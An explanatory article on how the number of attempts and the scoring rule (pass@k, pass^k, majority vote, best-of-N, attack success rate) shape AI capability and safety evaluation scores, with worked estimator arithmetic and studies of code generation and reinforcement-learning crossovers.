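# How many attempts to count in AI capability and safety evaluations

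## What a counting rule is and why it changes a score

Developers, researchers and government institutes test AI models by setting them tasks and recording how many they complete. Some tests measure ability, such as writing software, solving mathematics problems or breaking into computer networks. Others measure safety, usually by checking whether a model refuses requests it should refuse. In both kinds of test, the tester has to decide how many attempts to allow at each task and how to score the task when the attempts have different results. These choices can change a score substantially without any change to the model.

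Repeated attempts at a task can give different results because a language model's output varies from run to run. The model builds its answer out of tokens (words or pieces of words) and picks each one partly at random from the likely continuations, so an early difference between two runs can lead to very different answers. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero, the model should in theory pick the likeliest token every time and repeat itself, but in practice its output still varies. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. It tested twelve combinations of model, temperature and scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools), running each one ten times. A combination's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across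 its ten runs, and the spread was no smaller at temperature zero. If a new model beats an old one by two points on one run each, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

Scores vary much more between runs on single tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that, across four tasks, 42% of agent configurations finished the task in some runs but not in others.

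### Attempts, judges and scores

An attempt is one run of a model, or of an attacker against a model, on one task, ending in a verdict from a judge. The judge may be a person, a program such as a suite of software tests, or another model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls these a "trial" and a "grader", and defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria. In a safety test, the task is a harmful goal, such as getting help with a phishing website, and an attempt succeeds when the judge decides that the model helped. Testers usually also set a separate limit on the tokens, time or money that one attempt may use.

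A counting rule states how many attempts each task gets, how the tester turns their results into a score, and when testing stops. These are the common ways of turning results into a score:

| Rule | How it works | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt rate (pass@1) | Take the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks | How often does one try work? |
| pass@k | Count a task if at least one of k attempts succeeds | Can the model do this at all, given k tries and someone who can recognise a success? |
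| pass^k | Count a task only if all k attempts succeed | Can a user rely on the model every time? |
| Majority vote (cons@k) | Submit the most common of k answers as the single answer | How good is one answer that costs k runs? |
| Best-of-N | Let a scorer or checker keep one of N attempts, and count only that one | How good are the model and the checker together? |

The right counting rule depends on how the system will be used. A programmer who can run tests on five proposed fixes needs only one that works. A customer who asks an airline's chatbot for a refund gets one conversation, and the airline wants every such conversation to go well. By the arithmetic in Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets through three conversations in a row only about 42% of the time.

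Stopping at the first success doesn't change a pass@k score, because later failures cannot undo that success, but it inflates an average success rate. Suppose a tester retries each task until an attempt succeeds, then records the task's success rate as one divided by the number of attempts. If the model's true success rate is 10% on every task, the average of the recorded rates will be about 26%.

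Safety researchers call the score the attack success rate (ASR). It is the share of harmful goals on which the judge finds that the attacker succeeded, and ASR@k allows k attempts per goal. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, stress that the ASR is a fraction of goals, not of responses. For example, if an attacker collects ten responses for each of 100 goals, and exactly one response per goal is harmful, then 10% of the responses are harmful but ASR@10 is 100%.

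### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Call the probability that one attempt succeeds p. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

Nguyen and colleagues work through the case p = 0.01, where each attempt succeeds 1% of the time. The chance of at least one success is a little under 10% with 10 attempts, about 60% with 90, and 95% with 300, although neither the model nor the attack has improved. The chance of succeeding on all k attempts is p^k, which shrinks as k grows.

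Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and that p stays fixed. Nguyen and colleagues warn that these assumptions may not hold for an adaptive attack, in which the attacker reads each refusal and rewords the next request. A success at very large k also does not always mean much. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 in tests of reasoning, arguing that with many more attempts, flawed reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer by chance and models become harder to tell apart.

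### Why the average is not enough

The formula applies to one task. A benchmark's average success rate is not enough to calculate its score for k attempts, because the score also depends on how success rates vary across tasks. Suppose two models both score 10% on a single attempt. Model A has a 10% chance of solving each task, while Model B always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest. If one success in ten attempts is enough, Model A solves 1 − 0.9^10 of the tasks on average, or about 65%, and Model B still solves 10%. If all ten attempts must succeed, Model A's score falls to almost zero and Model B's stays at 10%. All three scores are correct, but the models tie on pass@1, Model A is far ahead on pass@10, and Model B is ahead on pass^10.

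Real models lie somewhere between. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview, had a single-attempt rate of 34.4%. If every task had been equally hard for it, five attempts would have brought pass@5 to about 88% and pass^5 to about 0.5%. The measured figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. For a given average, unequal difficulty always makes pass@k lower and pass^k higher than equal difficulty would, because extra attempts rarely change the result on tasks that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Some of the tasks it nearly never solves may be impossible. Anthropic's guide says that zero successes in 100 attempts by a leading model most often means the task is broken.

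The hardest tasks also determine the shape of the curve as k grows. On any one task, the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially with k, yet earlier studies had found that scores over whole benchmarks improved much more slowly, along a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that a small share of tasks with tiny success rates is enough to produce this slower improvement. For example, if single-attempt success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average is 50%, and the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after ten. If every task had a 50% success rate, that share would be 0.1%. When the rates vary in this way, each halving of the unsolved share requires roughly doubling the number of attempts.

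Schaeffer and colleagues found the pattern in both mathematics problems and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with requests it is meant to refuse. The exception they found, Meta's small model Llama 3 8B, supports the explanation. It complied with every harmful prompt within the attempts allowed, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the rise in its ASR, which climbed faster than any power law.

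A change can leave the average single-attempt success rate the same but substantially change the score for many attempts, because that score also depends on how success rates are spread across prompts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models and sampled 49 responses per prompt at each setting. The one-response ASR stayed around 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 still rose with temperature. Higher temperature lowered the success rate on many prompts but raised it on others from effectively zero to slightly above, which was enough to give those prompts a good chance of at least one success in 49 attempts.

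### When only one answer counts

Pass@k assumes that somebody knows which attempt was right. Majority vote and best-of-N don't make that assumption, so their scores are lower. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open models 150 competition-mathematics questions and took 16 responses to each. The correct answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7% of cases, while the majority vote was correct in 78.4%. A developer could publish either number from the same responses.

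More votes do not always help. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) explains that repeated voting favours whichever answer the model is already more likely to give, right or wrong. In one example, a model answers a set of two-choice questions, with an 80% chance of being right on three-fifths of them and a 30% chance on the rest. A single call scores 60%, and a majority vote of five scores 63%. With more votes, the score falls back towards 60%, because the majority becomes reliably right on the easier questions and reliably wrong on the harder ones.

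A best-of-N score depends on how accurate the checker is. According to *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), no method of selecting among k attempts can beat pass@k, and only a perfect checker can match it. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time, and its checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. A system that submits the first accepted answer scores about 9% with ten attempts, close to what a perfect checker would give. But only about half of the accepted answers are right, so the score levels off near 50% however many attempts the system makes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the general result that an imperfect checker does about as well as a perfect one when attempts are few but hits a ceiling when they are many. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of mathematics problems that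 a small Llama model solved at least once from 82.9% to 98.44%, while majority voting and selection by a scoring model stopped improving at around 100 attempts.

### More capable and less safe

Pass@k and ASR@k are calculated the same way, but a higher pass@k makes a model look better, while a higher ASR@k makes it look less safe. A developer who wanted flattering numbers would therefore allow many attempts on a coding benchmark and few to an attacker. Tests for dangerous abilities also measure capability, but the developer would want a low score on them and so would again be tempted to allow few attempts.

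These tests matter because developers have said they will add safeguards or hold back a model if it reaches certain levels of ability, called dangerous-capability thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such promises as if-then commitments. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by the additional harm to expect from the model.

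In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model Astra, and paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Under OpenAI's definition, one way for a model to be Critical is that it "can" find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The definition gives no number of attempts, so someone has to decide whether a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries qualifies.

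Outsiders mostly learn of such results from a system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tested capabilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, opens with a summary of the evaluations the company ran before release. California now requires developers of the most advanced models to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) interprets the law as allowing them to do so in a system card.

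### Choosing a question and choosing a result

It is fine to prefer one counting rule to another. Reporting pass@100, for example, is reasonable when software tests can pick out the working program, provided the report states that it counted 100 attempts. Selective reporting, by contrast, means choosing the counting rule or the published results after seeing which ones look best, without saying so. One form is top-k reporting, in which a developer publishes only the best one or best few of several runs, settings or model versions. Bjarnason and colleagues' ten runs of Qwen3-32B in one configuration averaged 23.9% and ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Publishing only the best run would have given a score 2.5 points above the average.

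Medicine has studied this problem for longer. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways published trials depart from their registered plans. One is to change the method of aggregation, such as by reporting the proportion of patients who responded instead of the average outcome, which is very nearly a change of counting rule. In one study the paper cites, a third of 389 trials had changed a registered primary outcome, and those trials reported larger effects. According to the paper, whether a change is biased depends on when the researchers made it, why, whether they disclosed it and how it relates to the results. The same tests seem right for AI scores.

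Medicine's usual remedy, registering the plan before collecting the data, works poorly for AI evaluations. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a released model is always available, so a researcher can run an analysis, look at the result and revise the analysis before registering anything. It proposes registering the analysis for a model that has not been released yet. That may restrain outside researchers, but it would restrain a developer much less, because the developer has the next model before anyone else does.

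## Success in at least one of k attempts: code generation and HumanEval

Pass@k entered AI evaluation through code generation, where a tester can check an answer by running it. Researchers had mostly scored generated programs by comparing their text with a reference solution, which penalises correct programs that are written differently. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that writes "if (b)" where the reference has "if (b == true)". The two mean the same, but an exact text comparison marks the model's version wrong.

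Kulal and colleagues built a system that translated pseudocode (a line-by-line description of a program in plain English) into C++. It produced up to 100 candidate translations for each line, then tried combinations until one passed a set of public tests or the budget of trials ran out. It had to submit a single program, which counted as a success only if it also passed a set of hidden tests. The system succeeded 25.6% of the time with its first choice and 44.7% of the time with a budget of 100 trials. They called the measure "success rate at B", where B is the number of trials allowed.

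Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave pass@k its present form in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. To test Codex, they wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. They wrote the problems by hand because public code already contains solutions to many published problems. Each problem gives the opening line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. An attempt succeeds if the function passes all of the problem's unit tests, which are automatic checks that code gives the right output for a given input.

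The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt, 46.8% with ten and 72.3% with a hundred (the paper's abstract gives 70.2%). Three of the problems the paper prints had single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If attempts are independent, ten attempts would solve the second problem about 84% of the time, and a hundred would solve the third about 39% of the time.

Chen and colleagues could sample 200 programs per problem, or 32,800 for one model at one setting, because unit tests checked them and nobody had to read them. When they reversed the task and had a model describe existing code in English, they had no automatic check, so they graded ten descriptions per problem by hand. Programmers already judge code by tests, and Chen and colleagues defend repeated sampling as an approximation of how programmers work through several fixes.

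The best settings for a model depend on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Higher temperatures make attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to succeed. A developer's pass@1 and pass@100 may therefore come from different settings of the same model.

### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

The direct way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and check whether any succeeds. This method gives the right answer on average, as Chen and colleagues point out, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it biased. The results are noisy, however, because each task yields only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues recommend making a larger number of attempts, n, counting the successes, c, and calculating the probability that k attempts chosen at random from the n would include at least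 one success.

Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The calculation for one task then goes as follows:

1. There are C(n, k) ways to select k of the n attempts.
2. A selection contains no success if all k attempts come from the n − c failures. There are C(n − c, k) such selections.
3. The share of selections with no success is therefore C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).
4. Subtracting from 1 gives the share with at least one success:

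pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k attempts fail, every selection of k attempts includes a success, so the estimate is 1. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, two succeed, and the tester wants to estimate pass@4. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to select four attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.786.

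This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would equal the true pass@k on average over many repetitions of the whole exercise. Because the attempts are independent, any selection of k attempts contains only failures with probability (1 − p)^k, where p is the true single-attempt success rate. The expected share of selections with only failures is therefore also (1 − p)^k. The selections overlap, but this does not change the expected value.

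Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by algebra. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so the expected share of all-failure selections is the sum, over every possible number of successes i, of

[C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i)

The three counting terms simplify to C(n − k, i). Taking (1 − p)^k outside the sum leaves the binomial probabilities for n − k attempts, which add up to 1, so the sum equals (1 − p)^k, as required.

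### Why the simple formula gives too low a score

The plug-in method estimates p as c/n and puts it into 1 − (1 − p)^k. With two successes in eight attempts and k = 4, it gives 1 − 0.75^4 = 0.684, while the selection formula gives 0.786. The plug-in method is equivalent to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same failed attempt can come up again and the chance of a failure stays at 6/8 on every draw. The selection formula assumes four different attempts, so the chance of drawing another failure falls from 6/8 to 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5 as failures are removed.

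The plug-in figure might look like the better one here, since 0.684 is the true pass@4 of a model whose success rate really is 25%. But the tester does not know the true rate, and the same model will often get one success in eight, or three. This table shows what each method reports for a model with a true rate of 25%:

| Successes in 8 attempts | How often this happens | Plug-in estimate of pass@4 | Selection formula |
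|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.7% | 0.414 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 31.1% | 0.684 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 20.8% | 0.847 | 0.929 |
| 4 | 8.7% | 0.938 | 0.986 |
| 5 or more | 2.7% | 0.980 or more | 1 |
| Average | | 0.607 | 0.684 |

The plug-in method is right when the number of successes equals its expected value, but its errors above and below that point do not cancel. One success fewer lowers the estimate by 0.27, while one more raises it by only 0.16, because pass@k rises more slowly as p grows. On average, the method gives 0.607 for a model whose true pass@4 is 0.684.

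Chen and colleagues found that the plug-in score rises with n, the number of samples, but is still too low when n is more than five times k. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model with the same k and get different scores because one could afford more samples. Differences in n are common. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of the code model StarCoder took 200 samples per problem from open models but only 20 from models they reached through a paid interface. With the selection formula, a smaller n makes the score noisier but does not lower it on average.

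The choice of formula doesn't matter at k = 1, where both reduce to c/n. According to *PythonSaga*, pass@1 is the only figure reported for most code models. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on code generation, gives the full formula for its main measure but then uses it at k = 1, where it is just an average. The formula is more useful when a tester wants several values of k, since one batch of 200 attempts gives pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100. It cannot give pass@k when k is larger than n. Estimating those values requires further assumptions about how success rates vary.

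### Noise when k is close to n

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value in a single run. When k equals n, there is only one possible selection of k attempts, so the formula gives either 1 or 0 for each task. If the same model, with its 25% success rate, makes eight attempts at a task, its true pass@8 is 0.90, but the estimate will be 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise.

A single lucky success can raise pass@k far more than pass@1. If one of n attempts succeeds, the formula estimates pass@k as exactly k/n. One success in 200 attempts therefore raises a task's estimated pass@1 from 0 to 0.005 and its pass@100 from 0 to 0.5. On a 30-question test with eight attempts per question, one success on an otherwise unsolved question adds 0.4 percentage points to the average success rate and 3.3 points to pass@8.

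*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this noise makes model rankings unstable and that pass@k has no simple formula for its uncertainty. It proposes using a Bayesian estimate of the single-attempt success rate instead. A Bayesian method starts with a prior, an assumption about how plausible each possible success rate is before any testing, and updates it with the results. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible at first, a task with c successes in n attempts gets the estimate (c + 1)/(n + 2). Two successes in eight attempts give an estimate of 0.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The method averages these estimates over the tasks and combines their uncertainties. It then treats two models adjacent in the ranking as tied unless their averages differ by at least 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference, which corresponds to 95% confidence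 in their order.

The first test of the Bayesian ranking used eleven simulated models, each a set of 30 biased coins with known chances of success. The Bayesian ranking approached the true order after fewer attempts than rankings by pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8. Models with similar success rates still took many attempts to separate. Two models with true rates of 60.8% and 62.1% came out in the right order only 83.7% of the time after 80 attempts per question, and reaching 95% confidence took about 199.

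Next they tested eleven real models on four sets of competition mathematics problems. They treated the ranking after 80 attempts per question as correct and measured how many attempts each method needed to reach that ranking and stay there. On problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, the Bayesian method needed about 44 attempts on average and the best version of pass@k needed about 70. On problems from Brown University's competition, the averages were 27 and 49. On the 2025 AIME, an American competition, even the Bayesian ranking did not reliably settle within 80 attempts.

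The tests on real models favour the Bayesian method because they use the ranking by average success rate as the correct one. Hariri and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior, the Bayesian estimate always ranks models in the same order as the average does. Their results therefore show that pass@k is a slow way to find the model with the highest single-attempt success rate. The model most likely to succeed at least once in eight attempts may be a different one, however much data the tester has.

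Hariri and colleagues' case for reporting uncertainty is stronger, and it does not require giving up pass@k. With the same uniform prior, two successes in eight attempts give an estimated pass@4 of 0.706, and the method also gives a range around that estimate. Allowing other priors brings back the problem of selective reporting. They suggest that results from an older version of a model could serve as the prior for a new one, but they also warn that people could pick priors to exaggerate performance, and ask anyone who supplies a prior to document it.

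### Who can tell which attempt worked

Even an exact pass@k overstates how useful a model is if nobody can find the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an "oracle" that knows the unit tests and picks the best of k samples. In their tests, Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when they used the unit tests to select a program, but 44.5% when they selected the one with the highest average token log-probability, a measure of the model's confidence. The 44.5% figure is the relevant one for someone who uses Codex to autocomplete code, because they have no tests to run and want a single suggestion.

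A few tests can close most of the gap. Problems in APPS, a larger set of programming exercises, come with three worked examples that the solver can see. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs per problem, discarded those that failed the examples, and scored the rest on the full tests. On the introductory problems, Codex's pass@1 was 4.1% without this filter and 22.8% with it. Unfiltered pass@100 was 20.2% and pass@1000 was 25.0%, so one program that had passed the three examples was more likely to be correct than 100 unfiltered programs were to include a correct one. This method is close to the original design of Kulal and colleagues, which used public tests to choose a program and hidden tests to score it.

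In 2024, *Large Language Monkeys* extended repeated sampling to as many as 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma 2B, a very small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system scored 43%. Repetition could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same scaffold solved 26.7% for $51. But the Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts, possibly because they had seen too little code in training.

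The gains largely disappeared on mathematics problems with no automatic checker. For the small Llama model, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the accuracy of the best method for choosing a final answer only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

The 56% on SWE-bench Lite needs some caution for the same reason. It counts a problem as solved if any of 250 attempts passed the benchmark's own tests, whereas the system that scored 43% submitted one answer. A programmer with a bug to fix usually has the project's existing tests, but not the ones that check for the fix. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, one attempt at each of five tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A user relying on the existing tests would have accepted one of its patches, which passed all 644 that the benchmark ran but failed both of the hidden tests for the behaviour it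 was supposed to change.

Automatic tests are also sometimes wrong. *Large Language Monkeys* reports that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky tests, which can pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. With a flaky test, every extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck, but removing those problems left the overall results similar. In the competitive programming set, the tests rejected at least one supposedly correct solution to 35 of the 122 problems checked.

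Pass@k is a fair measure of usefulness when the user can check answers about as well as the tester can. A mathematician who works in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, can discard 99 failed proofs and keep the hundredth. Checking still takes time, and pass@k doesn't account for that time or for the resources used to generate the attempts.

Some researchers use pass@k to study the model itself, which doesn't require anyone to pick out a correct attempt. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure exploration, or how widely a model searches among possible solutions. The paper studied language models that can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order. Filling in the most certain tokens first improved single attempts but made the attempts more alike, so repeating them helped less. For this purpose, a high pass@k is informative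 even if no user could benefit from it, though at large k some successes may be lucky guesses.

Their results also show how much HumanEval scores have risen. WeDLM-8B, with 8 billion parameters, solved about 73% of the problems in one attempt with a standard decoding method, slightly more than the 12-billion-parameter Codex had solved in a hundred. Scores for many attempts had approached the maximum years earlier. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code Llama at 43.3% for one attempt and 94.1% for a hundred, so pass@100 could do little to distinguish better models.

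### Test cases are not attempts

The selection formula works only if n is the number of separate attempts and c is the number that fully succeeded. Jiang and colleagues describe what happens when a tester enters counts of unit tests instead. Suppose an agent attempts a task once and its program passes four of ten tests. Setting n = 10, c = 4 and k = 5 gives a "pass@5" of 1 − 6/252, or 0.976. If another agent's program passes two of five tests, the formula gives 1.000, because any selection of five tests must include one that passed. Both agents failed their only attempt and passed 40% of the tests, so the difference between their scores comes entirely from the number of tests.

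The unit tests for one program are not independent trials, since they all run the same code and a single bug can make many of them fail. Passing one test also doesn't mean the program succeeds at the task. To see how large the error from treating tests as trials could be, Jiang and colleagues simulated three agents making eight attempts at each of ten tasks. The mistaken calculation gave scores between 0.96 and 0.98, and the correct one gave scores between 0 and 0.125. They write that current benchmarks make this mistake, but they demonstrate it only in their own implementation, CodeBench, so its frequency elsewhere is unknown.

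Reporting the share of tests passed can mislead even when evaluators use the formula correctly. In the five-task trial of Claude Code, the patches passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but only one of the five solved its task.

Jiang and colleagues call the corrected score "reliability@k" and describe it as the chance that a single deliberate attempt succeeds. That description is correct only when k = 1. For larger k, the score is ordinary pass@k, which rises with every extra attempt, so an agent that fails half the time would have a reliability@5 of 0.97.

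## Model rankings that reverse as k grows: base models and reinforcement learning

Two models that tie on one attempt can differ widely on ten, as Models A and B did above. Rankings can also reverse as k grows. The best-known reversal concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL for short), a standard way of turning a language model into a reasoning model. Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and have it attempt problems whose answers a program can check. Training then makes outputs like the successful ones more likely and those like the failures less likely.

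RL usually raises the single-attempt success rate by a lot, but researchers disagree about what the model has gained. It may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only solve more reliably the problems it could already solve occasionally. Pass@k seems to offer a way to tell, because a base model that can occasionally solve a problem should catch up with the RL model when both get enough attempts.

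Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models overtake RL models as k grows. They compared RL models with the base models they were trained from, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus Llama 3.1 8B. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to the AIME, and k went as high as 1,024. The RL models led at k = 1, but the base models were ahead on every benchmark by the time k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The pattern was the same for programming problems and questions about images, although the starting models in those tests had already had some training in following instructions.

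Model rankings can reverse even on a benchmark of two problems. Suppose the base model solves the easier problem on 30% of attempts and the harder one on 2%. After RL, it solves the easier one on 80% of attempts and the harder one never. RL raises pass@1 from 16% to 40% but limits pass@k to 50%. The base model's pass@k exceeds 50% at seven attempts and reaches 93% at a hundred.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what an RL model can do, partly because the base model solved nearly every AIME problem that the RL model solved. The base model also gave high probability to the RL model's written solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, the distilled model they tested, which was trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, stayed well above its base model as k grew.

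### Right answers by luck

Some of the right answers at large k may be lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform random guess is right one time in a thousand. The chance of at least one right guess in 1,000 tries is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

A program that guesses at random would therefore have a pass@1 of 0.1%, a pass@128 of 12% and a pass@1000 of 63%, which is about 19 of the 30 problems in a year's AIME. Language models can guess better than this. A model that narrowed each answer down to 50 candidates, including the correct one, and picked among them at random would have a pass@128 of about 92%.

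Lucky guesses probably help base models more than RL models. Base models give more varied answers, while a model that keeps repeating one wrong answer is unlikely to guess the right one. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, trained a small Qwen model with RL and found that the average number of different answers it gave to a problem fell from 18.2 to about 4.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions by hand. Among the GSM8K problems that a model had solved on fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the RL model had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On the AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six. Their programming results are also evidence against luck, since guesses almost never pass a full set of unit tests. Luck therefore can't explain every crossing, but six AIME problems are a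 small sample.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked reasoning on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning written before it) are correct. It uses the usual pass@k formula, with c counting only those attempts. A small DeepSeek model judged each chain several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL model built from it. On CoT-Pass@K, the RL model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts.

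The result is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. RL made less difference on two easier benchmarks, and none on Minerva. Errors by the judge could also affect the comparison. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of flawed solutions, a base model with 100 flawed solutions to a problem gets credit 63% of the time. That error favours the base model, so it can't account for the RL model's lead. The lead could be explained by the opposite error, if the judge tends to reject reasoning from the base model that is valid but untidy. Wen and colleagues made this explanation less likely by checking some of the hardest cases by hand and reporting results under both strict and lenient voting rules.

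They also prove that rewarding correct answers pushes a model towards correct reasoning, assuming correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. This seems correct, but it doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' position. If training raised the share of attempts that soundly solve a problem from 1% to 50%, the theorem would hold, but the model could already solve that problem before training.

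### Longer training

Another reply is that the RL models in these comparisons had not trained for long enough. The ProRL paper, which introduces an Nvidia method for much longer RL training, suggests that earlier experiments trained models on only one subject and stopped before the models had properly explored.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with ProRL, tested this on individual questions, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but it never solved 175 that the base model did. In mathematics alone, it gained 9 and lost 62. The gains were clearer on three kinds of puzzle, including one about colouring graphs, where the first ProRL model kept its lead at the largest k tested. On a leg-counting puzzle, that model led the base model 28% to 4% with one attempt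 but trailed it 30% to 40% with 1,024.

Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average will solve it at least once in only about 63% of runs of that length. But chance alone would produce roughly as many gains as losses, and here the losses outnumber the gains by more than three to one. So longer training widened what the model could solve on some tasks but narrowed it overall.

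One of their comparisons deserves less weight. On the 2024 AIME, the base model's pass@8192 was 93.3% and the first ProRL model's was 83.3%, but random guessing would score 99.97% with the same number of attempts.

### Results from 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. In each round of RL, the model typically makes eight attempts at a problem. If one succeeds, the success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it still makes the model's outputs more alike, at the expense of other problems. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised average pass@1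 on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

During such runs, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, while a larger number went the other way. A falling pass@256 can therefore hide real gains. They then changed the training to concentrate on problems that the model rarely or never solved. These are the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

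| Attempts (k) | Base model | Standard RL (GRPO) | RL concentrated on unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 86.3% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% | 89.4% |
| 64 | 94.0% | 91.0% | 94.8% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |

Standard RL falls behind the base model between four and eight attempts, while the modified version never does. The modified version leads the base model by only two problems at 256 attempts, so it is fairer to call that a tie. Even so, the reversal seems to come from the standard way of doing RL rather than from RL in general.

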